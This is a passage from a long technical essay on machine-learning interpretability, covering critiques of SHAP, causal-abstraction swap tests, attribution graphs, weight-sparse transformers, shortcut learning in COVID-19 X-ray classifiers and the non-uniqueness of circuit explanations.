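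*Explainability is Not a Game* illustrates this with a small college that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. For honours students, the prediction is always 1. Among other students, it is 4 for arts students from non-urban households, 7 for arts students from urban households, and 0 for everyone else. For an honours student from a city who studies sciences, the prediction is therefore 1, and honours status alone guarantees it.

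*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) calculates Shapley values from averages over all 12 kinds of student. The values are 0 for honours status, 1/12 for the urban household and −½ for the field of study. Honours status gets zero because its effects cancel out. Adding it first lowers the average prediction from 17/12 to 1, while adding it last raises the prediction from ½ to 1. The field of study gets a negative value because the average prediction is lower for scientists than for students in general.

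The example is correct, but its scores explain the number of activities, while the question is why the prediction is 1 rather than any other answer. If the output is recoded as 1 when the prediction is 1 and 0 otherwise, honours status gets ½ and the other features get 0, as the critics would want. This particular failure comes from explaining the number instead of the decision.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one even in yes/no classifiers, whatever the number of features. The toy classifier contains a mild case. It labels the fox in the field "cat", and the only sufficient reason is {W, E}, so the background is irrelevant. Yet averaging over all eight rows gives whiskers and ears Shapley values of ⅓ each and the missing indoor background −⅙. The background's value is negative because, among all eight pictures,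 those without an indoor background are less often labelled "cat".

By 2025 the critics had traced the problem to the value function and kept Shapley's formula. *The Explanation Game* (2025) and *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) explore other value functions. In the value function that Létoffé and colleagues recommend, v(S) is 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the output and 0 otherwise. A feature then gets a score of zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The fox's whiskers and ears get ½ each, the background gets 0, and the college student's honours status gets 1.

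Létoffé and colleagues also compared a tool based on this function, nuSHAP, with SHAP on 11 datasets. They measured how much the two tools' rankings of the top five features overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. Average overlap was 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers, about 0.4 on spam emails and zero on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation", which overstates the result for the smaller datasets. Low overlap doesn't show which tool is wrong, since the two are designed to measure different things.

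Defenders of SHAP have mostly replied that it is useful. Létoffé and colleagues quote one defence that points to discoveries made with SHAP and to more than 34,000 citations of the original paper, and answer that popularity can't establish rigour. Molnar, in *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, argues more generally against what he calls "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on a method before researchers have fully defined what it measures. He accepts many of the criticisms, but mainly as guidance for research.

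Raskutti and colleagues' distinctions suggest a better reply. It is reasonable to ask whether a feature could belong to a guarantee of the output, and also how it shifts the average output, and a feature can matter for one question and not the other. On that view, the critics have refuted a common reading of SHAP, on which a value of zero means that the feature played no part, but not its use as a measure of shifts in the average. Their practical warning still applies, because few people who look at a SHAP chart want to know about average outputs over imaginary inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) had similarly argued that Shapley values are not a natural answer to what people want from an explanation.

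### SHAP on the internal features of a language model

Attribution methods work on any list of numbers, including the internal features, or latents, that a sparse autoencoder finds. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (October 2026) checked such attributions against interventions on the latents themselves. They ran sentences from film reviews through GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and used an autoencoder to split the activations of one layer into 32,768 latents. They then trained a linear probe to predict from these latents whether a sentence was positive, with 76% accuracy, and used SHAP to assign each latent its share of the probe's score.

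They tested the 116 latents that the probe used and that were active in at least 5% of sentences. They increased each latent in turn and measured how far this shifted GPT-2's next-word prediction towards "wonderful" or "awful". The size of the SHAP values had a rank correlation of 0.256 with the size of these shifts, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For direction, the correlation was −0.054, which is indistinguishable from zero. The probe's raw weights had a much higher correlation for direction, at 0.410. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network gave similar results for SHAP, with 0.279 for size and no significant correlation for direction.

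SHAP may not be responsible for all of this, because the attributions explain the probe, while the effects are changes in GPT-2's own predictions. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison because people use such attributions to learn about the language model. But even a perfect explanation of the probe would fail the test if GPT-2 used the latents differently from the probe.

The result for direction also has a simpler cause, which is that the SHAP values were averaged. With a linear probe, the SHAP value of a latent in one sentence is its weight times the difference between its activity there and its average activity in 100 background sentences. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged these values over 2,000 other sentences from the same collection. A latent's average activity should be nearly the same in both samples, so the sign of the small remaining difference is largely chance, and the averaged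 value can have the opposite sign to the weight. Values for individual sentences don't have this problem. Among latents active in a given sentence, their correlation with the direction of the effect was 0.144, which is weak but better than −0.311 for the averaged values.

For the neural-network probe, the attributions from SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, far more strongly than with the measured effects. Methods that highlight the same features may therefore share the same error.

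Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP scored 0.79 at identifying the latents that had changed, where guessing would score 0.50. When they deleted a sentence's only emotional word, it scored 0.52, although GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. They suggest that a deletion shifts many latents slightly, so no single one stands out.

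## Features as steps in an internal computation

An attribution doesn't reveal what the network does with a feature. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) raise this problem for internal activations in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. A score for one location doesn't show what the network combines there, or what it later combines the result with.

As a claim about the network's route from input to label, "cat because of the whiskers and pointed ears" combines several claims that each need their own evidence: some activations represent the whiskers, others represent the ears, the network combines the two into a further internal feature, such as a count, and that feature produces the label.

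### A car detector made of parts

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced such steps in InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. One unit in a middle layer detects cars, using input from units in earlier layers, including detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. Olah and colleagues call a group of features and the weights that connect them a circuit.

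The weights show how the parts fit together. In a convolutional network, the connection between two units is a small grid of weights, for instance 5 by 5, with one weight for each relative position. Activity at a position excites the later unit if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Windows excite the car detector most at the top of the grid, and wheels excite it most at the bottom. An explanation of this unit's output that mentions only wheels and windows is therefore incomplete, because their arrangement also matters.

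Visualization provides evidence that the earlier units detect wheels and windows, which the weights alone don't show. Researchers adjust the pixels of an image step by step to raise a unit's activation, then look at the result. If wheels appear, wheels must excite the unit, because every change to the image served to raise the activation. But other things may excite it too. For example, one unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

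Olah and colleagues report no intervention on the car circuit, so the last link, from the car detector to the label "car", has the weakest support. It is also the hardest to follow, because it runs through units that a researcher would label as dog detectors. The layer after the car detector has no separate unit for cars. It spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, which saves units and causes little confusion as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

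Interventions do support accounts of other circuits in the same network. InceptionV1 processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate pathways before it joins them. Olah reports in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that the network misclassifies animals that face right without the detector for right-facing heads and necks. This is strong evidence because the account of the circuit predicts this particular failure. Olah's team also set the weights of hundreds of units by hand, based on their account of how the network detects curves, and the resulting curve detectors behaved much like the learned ones. At the time, the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units quite well.

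### The swap test

The theory of causal abstraction makes precise the claim that a network reaches its output through particular steps. A researcher first writes down the algorithm that the network supposedly follows, as a list of variables with a rule for computing each one. The researcher then aligns the algorithm with the network by assigning each variable a group of activations and a rule for translating their values into the variable's value. The alignment can ignore activations that play no part in the explanation. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the corresponding change to the aligned activations. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the general theory.

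The main test is the interchange intervention, or swap test. It uses two inputs, a base and a source:

1. Run the network on the source and record the activations aligned with one variable.
2. Run the network on the base, but put the recorded activations in place of the base's own, and let the later layers continue from there.
3. Make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

In the 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then adds the third. If the base is 1, 2, 3 and the source is 4, 5, 6, replacing the base's subtotal with the source's should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which isn't the correct sum for either input. The hypothesis holds if the network gives the predicted answer for every pair of inputs and every variable. With single digits there are 1,000 possible inputs, so there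 are a million pairs to check for each variable.

Suppose someone claims that a network for the toy classifier counts the features and outputs "cat" when the count is at least 2. To test the claim, a researcher can use the seal on the beach as the base and the fox in the field as the source. The seal has only whiskers, so its count is 1, while the fox has whiskers and pointed ears, so its count is 2. The researcher runs the network on the fox, records the activations that supposedly hold the count, and copies them into the run on the seal. If the claim is right, the network should now label the seal "cat".

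This swap alone is weak evidence that the activations hold a count, because activations that held only the finished label would pass it too. A more detailed claim, such as that the network adds whiskers and ears first and the indoor background afterwards, allows a better test. With the armchair as the base and the seal as the source, the subtotals for whiskers and ears are 0 and 1. If the seal's subtotal replaces the armchair's in the armchair's run, the indoor background brings the total to 1 + 1 = 2, and the output should be "cat". Copying the source's label couldn't produce this result, because the network labels both original pictures "not cat".

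If the network does pass on only the count, then its later steps treat the fox exactly like the hamster, which has whiskers and an indoor background. The familiar explanation is then more specific than the mechanism. In the 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues cite the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson wrongly suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one. Similarly, the last step of the counting network responds to the presence of any two features.

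### Partial success

A real network rarely matches the algorithm on every swap, so researchers report the share of swaps on which the two give the same output, called interchange intervention accuracy. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as a graded measure of faithfulness.

A false account can still get a fairly high score. Suppose a researcher claims that some activations hold the subtotal of whiskers and ears, but they hold only the whiskers, and the network adds the ears later along with the background. The toy table gives 64 pairs of base and source, and the false claim predicts the right output for 48 of them, or 75%. Every failure comes from a pair in which one picture has pointed ears and the other doesn't, so a researcher who happened to test only pairs that match on ears would get a perfect score.

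An early test on the language model BERT had limited success. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) tests whether BERT works out how two words are related and then takes account of negation. It reports trying 36 locations in the model, choosing the most promising one, and searching for groups of examples on which BERT behaved like the proposed algorithm. The search found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. Because the search selected examples that fit the algorithm, these groups are weaker evidence than correct predictions about new examples would be.

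The 2021 study used a harder task, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another when both may contain words like "every", "some" and "no". A version of BERT got 88% right, and an older type of model got 46%. Swap tests showed that BERT partly followed the logical procedure that had generated the correct answers, while the weaker model showed no sign of it. The comparison matters because BERT's result would be weak evidence if any network could pass the tests.

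### When other components compensate

Removal, also called ablation, is a common alternative to swapping. Researchers set a component's activation to zero, or to its average, and see whether the output changes. Either value can put the network into a state that no input produces. For example, the average count over the eight rows of the toy table is 1.5, but the count for any picture is a whole number.

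Removal can also mislead because other components make up for the loss. Suppose unit P in the toy network holds the count, and a backup unit Q holds it too but adds only the amount by which P falls short:

score = P + relu(Q − P)

For the fox, both units hold 2. The score is 2 + 0 = 2, and the label is "cat". With P removed, the score is 0 + 2 = 2, and the label is still "cat". Removing only Q also leaves the score and label unchanged. P supplied the entire score in the original run, but a researcher might conclude from removing it that it did nothing.

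One remedy is to remove P while holding the backup's contribution at its original value of 0. The score then falls to 0, which shows what P contributed directly. The ordinary removal test instead measures how the network performs without P after everything downstream has adjusted.

The swap test can also reveal the backup if the researcher swaps in both directions. Putting the fox's P into the seal's run gives 2 + 0 = 2, and the output changes to "cat", as the counting account predicts. But putting the seal's P into the fox's run gives 1 + 1 = 2, so the label stays "cat" when the account predicts "not cat". Putting both the seal's P and its Q into the fox's run gives 1 + 0 = 1, and the label changes to "not cat" as predicted. The researcher therefore has to align the count with both units, and an explanation that mentions only P is incomplete.

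A related test, causal scrubbing, checks whether a network's behaviour stays the same when researchers replace its activations with those from other inputs that are equivalent under the explanation. If the toy network uses only the count, replacing the fox's count activations with the hamster's will not change any output. A change would show that the activations carry other information that affects the output.

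### Matching every step

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation explanatorily faithful to a model, over a given range of data, to the extent that the intermediate activations it predicts at each layer closely match the model's. They contrast this with behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the explanation and the model give the same outputs.

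The rule "count the features and compare with 2" is behaviourally faithful to every program that produces the toy table. It is explanatorily faithful only to a program that computes an intermediate value of 1 for the seal, 2 for the fox and 3 for the cat on the sofa. For a real network, someone also has to specify how the activations should represent a count of 2, which is what the alignment in a swap test specifies.

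Activations need more than a matching pattern to represent whiskers, according to criteria that Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about whiskers, and the model must use that information. These two criteria correspond to the claims of encoding and use. The activations must also be able to misrepresent, which a swap can test. If researchers copy the relevant activations from a picture with whiskers into the run for a picture without them, the model should become more likely to treat the second picture as having whiskers.

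A complete trace of the computation is always a perfectly faithful explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the straightforward explanation and point out that it is a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. But it is rarely concise or illuminating, so faithfulness can't be the only aim. Researchers want an account that is much shorter than the trace but still matches the computation at each stage.

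### Explanations as nested pseudocode

Olah's slides show the goal as a program with lines such as "is_window", "is_wheel" and "is_car", each with question marks in place of a definition. Reverse engineering the network means filling in the definitions.

A strict version of this goal is nested pseudocode, a readable outline of a program in which every named step opens into an outline of its own. For a network that classifies photographs by the toy rule, the top levels might be:

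label = "cat" if count ≥ 2, otherwise "not cat"
count = has_whiskers + has_ears + is_indoors
has_whiskers = several thin curves on either side of a nose

The definitions of "thin curve" and "nose" would follow, and so on down to pieces of the network small enough for a person to work through with pen and paper in an hour. Putting the pieces back together has to give the original network, or something so close that the differences don't matter. The names of the pieces also have to mean something to a reader. Splitting a network of 256 layers into "the first 128 layers" and "the last 128 layers" is accurate but doesn't explain what either half does.

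The main objection is that the result may be too large to read. Training rewards a network for correct answers, not for being easy to understand, so a capable network may come out as thousands of modules with too many interactions for any team of people to follow. Programmers already find it easier to rewrite other people's code than to understand it, even though people wrote that code deliberately. Some of the steps might also use concepts that people can't grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the conjecture that humans can understand everything important in such systems "Explanatory Optimism". They consider some form of it necessary for this research to succeed, but they offer no argument that it is true.

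One reply is that training could also reward a simple quantity that tends to make networks readable. Researchers have tried this and have also tried translating ordinary networks into more readable parts.

### Attribution graphs

In 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a method of the translating kind. *Circuit Tracing* describes attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps an 18-layer language model took to handle one prompt. The model is a transformer, which has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token to another. MLP layers, which resemble the small network in Barratt's formula, then process each token's activations separately.

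MLP layers are hard to interpret, so the method replaces them with transcoders. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing one set of activations. Only a few of its features are active at once, and researchers can name them the same way they name an autoencoder's latents.

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, adapted the method to FLUX.1, a model that generates images from text, and set out the remaining steps in detail. They run the model on one prompt and freeze the attention layers, so that each position draws on the others exactly as it did in that run. They replace each MLP layer they study with its transcoder and add a correction for whatever the transcoder got wrong. With these parts fixed, the input to any chosen feature is a plain sum, apart from a constant. Each earlier feature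 contributes

its activation × the combined weight of its direct paths to the chosen feature

and the corrections contribute too, as "error" nodes in the graph. Suppose a feature for cat eyes receives a total input of 2.0, with 1.2 from a feature for the word "cat", 0.3 from a feature for round shapes and 0.5 from error nodes. The graph then leaves a quarter of that input without an explanation.

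The corrections make the replacement model's output exactly match the original model's on the prompt under study, however bad the transcoders are. Evidence for the graph therefore has to come from the size of the error nodes and from interventions on the graph's features, rather than from this match.

Freezing the attention layers also means that if the model copied information from the word "cat" to some part of the image, the graph shows what it copied but not why it attended to that word. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of Anthropic's graphs in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, and add that the general connections between features are noisy, so researchers need a separate graph for each prompt to get a clean circuit. This is less of a drawback for a feature explanation, which also concerns a single input. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit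 tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps a model took.

The graphs in the 2026 study are large, even though each explains a single feature at one position and one stage of generating the image. Building a graph took up to 1,000 backward passes through the model and about 40 minutes on a high-end chip. The table describes a typical graph for an image feature.

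| Stage | Nodes | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| Every position in the image counted separately | about 10,000 | not given here |
| Copies of the same feature merged | 900–1,000 | 270,000–410,000 |
| After pruning | roughly 400 | roughly 27,000–41,000 |

The pruning keeps the features that account for 80% of the total influence on the target. Mazur and colleagues then inspected 50 to 100 nodes per graph and grouped them to form a hypothesis. The graphs cover only the first 16 of the model's 57 blocks of layers, so they stop well before the finished image.

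The interventions are the more convincing part. Mazur and colleagues changed features chosen from a graph, generated new images, and in ten experiments had people label images without knowing which came from the altered model. In one experiment they tried to stop the model from giving an object its usual colour. Changing features chosen from the graph worked more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing the same number of features chosen because they were active at the same time. So the graph contained causal information that a list of active features lacks. But the team looked at about 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs, and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis, so it is hard to know how often the method would work on a feature picked at random.

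### Networks with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network itself readable. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections to trace.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15 with every other part of the model held at its average activation. That loss corresponds to giving the correct continuation a probability of about 86%. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well overall. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the rest of the model could not compensate.

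One task was to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer computes two features for the opening mark. One is active for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention layer uses the first feature to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The feature explanation "It closed with a double quotation mark because the string opened with one" can therefore be traced through every step of the computation. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this task uses 9 of them.

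In another task, the model had to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list was inside another list. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues describe the model as counting how deeply the lists are nested, but the circuit computes an average rather than a count, so its result also depends on the list's length. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly treats the list as nested. If the list grows to 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.1, and the model closes it with one bracket instead of two.

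Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the complete model. They could also cause the opposite error by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list. These errors are better evidence that the model averages than its good performance on the original task, where counting and averaging usually give the same answer. Long lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that those models may do something similar.

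Even this account is somewhat simpler than the model. In a few cases the researchers removed apparently redundant components by hand and scaled up the remaining ones to compensate. They believe the redundancy was harmless, but acknowledge that merging components this way can hide their other uses. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and parts omitted from the description have another 1,217.

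The method is also far from explaining a leading language model. Gao and colleagues chose three tasks because they looked simple and interpreted the circuits by hand, which took a researcher about a day per task. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. Gao and colleagues think more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description fits.

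To extend this work to ordinary models, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In the sparse model, they changed the feature for the type of quotation mark from double to single, then translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar experiment on a different task had a smaller effect. These preliminary results connect a readable circuit to a model that wasn't designed to be readable.

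Later work has tried to explain single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in the ordinary models used for comparison. However, one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each, so explaining it isn't enough to determine what it did for a particular input.

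## How different mechanisms can give the same answers

Two classifiers can give the same output for every input and still compute it differently. For example, at least three programs produce the toy classifier's table.

| Program | What it does | What happens for the cat on the sofa |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Adds up W, E and B, and outputs "cat" if the total is at least 2. | The total is 3. |
| Pairs | Looks for W and E, for W and B, and for E and B, and outputs "cat" if it finds any pair. | It finds all three pairs. |
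| Branching | Checks W. If W is present, it asks for "E or B"; if not, it asks for "E and B". | W is present, and so is "E or B". |

The programs agree on all eight pictures, so they have the same sufficient reasons, the same contrastive explanations and the same Shapley values for the decision. But "cat because of the whiskers and pointed ears" matches a different computation in each program. In the counting program, whiskers and ears each add a point, as the room does. The pairs program has a step that checks for this combination. In the branching program, the whiskers determine which test the program applies to the ears and the room.

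A swap test can distinguish the programs by copying activations from a run on a source picture into a run on a base picture. Suppose the base is the seal on the beach, which has only whiskers, and the source is the fox-shaped hedge, which has only pointed ears. Both pictures get the label "not cat". In the counting program, copying the hedge's count replaces a 1 with a 1, so the label stays "not cat". In the branching program, copying the hedge's answer to "E or B" replaces a no with a yes. Because the seal has whiskers, that answer decides the label, which changes to "cat".

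This swap doesn't separate counting from pairs, because neither picture contains a complete pair. The fox and the hamster do separate them:

| Base | Source | Value copied | Label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| seal (W) | hedge (E) | the count | not cat |
| seal (W) | hedge (E) | "E or B" | cat |
| fox (W, E) | hamster (W, B) | the count | cat |
| fox (W, E) | hamster (W, B) | "W and E" | not cat |

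Trained networks rarely agree on every possible input. The networks in the real cases below agree on most ordinary inputs or do a task about equally well, so unusual inputs can sometimes also reveal the difference between their mechanisms.

### Photographs as bags of patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built a network that can't use the arrangement of the parts in a photograph. They modified ResNet-50 to process each small square of a 224 by 224 pixel picture separately. The squares are 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network gives each square a score for every label, then averages the scores over the whole picture, so the result doesn't depend on where the squares are.

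With 33-pixel squares, the correct label was among the network's top five for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel squares, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet, a 2012 network that was not limited to small squares.

A network like this might label a picture "cat" because of the whiskers and pointed ears, even if the ears were underneath the whiskers. Brendel and Bethge give the example of a picture of five unconnected wheels, which would count more strongly for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle. They also looked for the squares that gave each label the most support. For the tench, a large fish, these often showed fingers against a greenish background, because people in the photographs were holding up their catch. Citing the fingers correctly explains this network's output, although no one would define a tench by them.

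It is harder to establish whether ordinary networks work the same way. The scores of VGG-16, a standard network, had a correlation of 0.88 with those of the 33-pixel version, but Brendel and Bethge acknowledge that similar scores don't show that the networks compute them the same way. So they scrambled photographs, keeping the local patterns but destroying the overall layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the scrambled pictures much harder to recognize. When two parts of a picture more than 30 pixels apart were blanked out together, the effect on VGG-16 was also nearly the sum of the effects of blanking out each one alone. Distant parts interacted more in deeper and more accurate networks.

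In a later study, Burgert and colleagues cut photographs into large squares and shuffled them. Both networks and people kept most of their accuracy, although people can certainly use an animal's overall shape. High accuracy on scrambled pictures therefore shows that a network can manage without the arrangement of parts, but doesn't show that it ignores the arrangement in intact pictures. InceptionV1's car detector responds most to windows above wheels, which is direct evidence that some ordinary networks do use arrangement.

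### X-ray classifiers that relied on the wrong marks

In 2020, several research groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. To find out what such networks relied on, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained their own in the same way for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Like the earlier groups, they took the positive and negative images from different places. The 408 positive images came from figures in publications and other online sources, and the 112,120 negative ones from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the collections therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly in training.

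On new images from the same collections, the network scored above 0.99, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On images from Spanish hospitals, it lost about half of its advantage over guessing. The score dropped by a similar amount when the network was trained on the Spanish images and tested on the first set. DeGrave and colleagues report scores of 0.70 and 0.76 for these two tests.

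Heat maps suggested that the networks were using the position of the shoulders and the markers that show the left or right side of the body. DeGrave and colleagues tested this by editing images. The table shows the network's scores in their examples, converted into probabilities of COVID-19.

| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negative image gets the marker from a positive one | about 1 in a million | about 50% |
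| Positive image gets the marker from a negative one | over 99.99% | about 98.7% |
| Shoulders in a negative image moved to the top corners | about 1 in 76,000 | just under 1% |

Swapping or moving random patches of the same size nearly always had a smaller effect, so the markers and the shoulders clearly affected the network's score. But with a cutoff of 50%, none of these edits would have changed the diagnosis, although the first came very close.

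The networks also seem to have learned some real signs of disease. When a second network altered negative images to resemble positive ones, it changed the lungs as well as the markers and borders. DeGrave and colleagues estimate that real signs accounted for only a minority of the classifiers' performance. They warn that a good score at a new hospital doesn't rule out shortcuts. A network might recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray, for example, which would improve its score if men were more likely to have COVID-19 at both hospitals.

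DeGrave said that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent" (University of Washington's Allen School, 2021). But the problem also occurs beyond COVID-19. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) describes earlier work on collapsed lungs, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest drain. One network scored 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. The patients who most need a diagnosis are those who have not yet had a drain inserted, and the network was less reliable for them. Newer models trained on both images and text gave similar results.

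Later studies have also found ways to reduce the problem. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that sharpness and contrast distinguished positive from negative images in COVIDx, an early open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. *RoentMod* describes a tool that adds signs of a chosen disease to a real X-ray while preserving the rest of the image. Its developers found that models trained to detect several diseases used signs of one as a shortcut to another, and that adding edited images to the training data removed this shortcut.

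### Two ways to add

The X-ray classifiers' failures on new data revealed that they had not learned the task properly. Two networks can also both solve a task properly by different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add whole numbers modulo 59, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. A clock face works modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

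The networks placed the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. The algorithm that Zhong and colleagues call the Clock adds the angles of the two numbers. The Pizza algorithm finds the midpoint of the straight line between them and gets the answer from the direction of that midpoint as seen from the circle's center.

On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 3 add up to 4, and so do 12 and 4. The midpoint of each pair lies in the direction of 2. The numbers 7 and 9 also add up to 4, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the circle. Finding the sum from the midpoint fails for numbers exactly opposite each other, such as 5 and 11 or 6 and 12, because their midpoints are all at the centre although the sums differ.

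For numbers a and b, the two algorithms give a possible answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is 2πk/59, and the whole number k determines the order of the numbers around the circle. Both scores are highest for the correct answer. The extra factor in the Pizza score is the distance from the midpoint to the centre, which shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides. Since 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs are nearly opposite and get weak scores. The networks use several circles with different values of k, which compensates for this.

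This factor let Zhong and colleagues tell the algorithms apart. In a network with its attention fixed at constant values, the score for the correct answer depended on the difference between the two numbers, as the Pizza formula predicts. When they isolated single circles, that formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. With only one circle left, the network was right 32.8% of the time and always failed when the two numbers differed by certain amounts. A similar network with ordinary attention showed no such pattern and used the Clock algorithm. The networks probably differ because Clock has to multiply the inputs, which attention makes easy, while Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU units can compute.

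Clock and Pizza may not be two different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) re-examined one of the Pizza networks and found that, like Clock networks, it follows an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 identify any number from 0 to 14. Only 8 has the remainders 2 and 3. In the networks, each cluster of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the clusters together pick out one.

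Both descriptions can be correct because one is more abstract than the other. The more detailed one is still needed to predict which sums a network will get wrong after someone removes all but one of its circles.

### Equally accurate models with different circuits

Even an identical training recipe can produce different mechanisms. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared ten training runs of the language model Pythia-160m that differed only in their random seed. Each model had to complete a sentence about two people by supplying the right name. The researchers ran swap tests on attention heads, the parallel components of an attention layer. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if copying its outputs from another prompt made the model prefer that prompt's answer more than 90% of the time.

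All ten models were between 91% and 99% accurate. One head was sufficient in two of them, four needed two heads, and three needed three. For the remaining model, the smallest sufficient set the search found had five heads.

The mechanism can also change during training without visibly affecting performance. In one run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 on, but the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%.

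### When too many explanations pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether enough swaps would leave only one explanation, using networks so small that they could check a huge number of candidates. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simple logic gates can compute XOR in many ways. For example, a network might check that "A or B" is true and "A and B" is false, or check whether either "A without B" or "B without A" is true.

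An explanation had to specify both the gates and the neurons that implement them. Méloux and colleagues kept the behaviour to be explained and the method of simplifying it fixed, so that any explanations that passed would be rivals and not answers to different questions. They searched in two directions:

- Starting from the network, they found 85 parts of it that computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. On average, each part had about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates.
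- Starting from the algorithm, they tried two candidates and looked for neurons that would pass every swap test. Both algorithms passed, with 159 different assignments of gates to neurons.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one assignment that passed the swap tests. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

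The first method gives weaker evidence. A part that computes XOR on its own may not be the part that computes it in the intact network, just as a backup unit can take over a job it doesn't normally do. The 159 assignments are more troubling, because they passed the swap tests. Some may be harmless, because when one layer passes a value to the next, both layers hold it, and Méloux and colleagues count the two locations as incompatible explanations. But that doesn't explain how two different algorithms can both pass.

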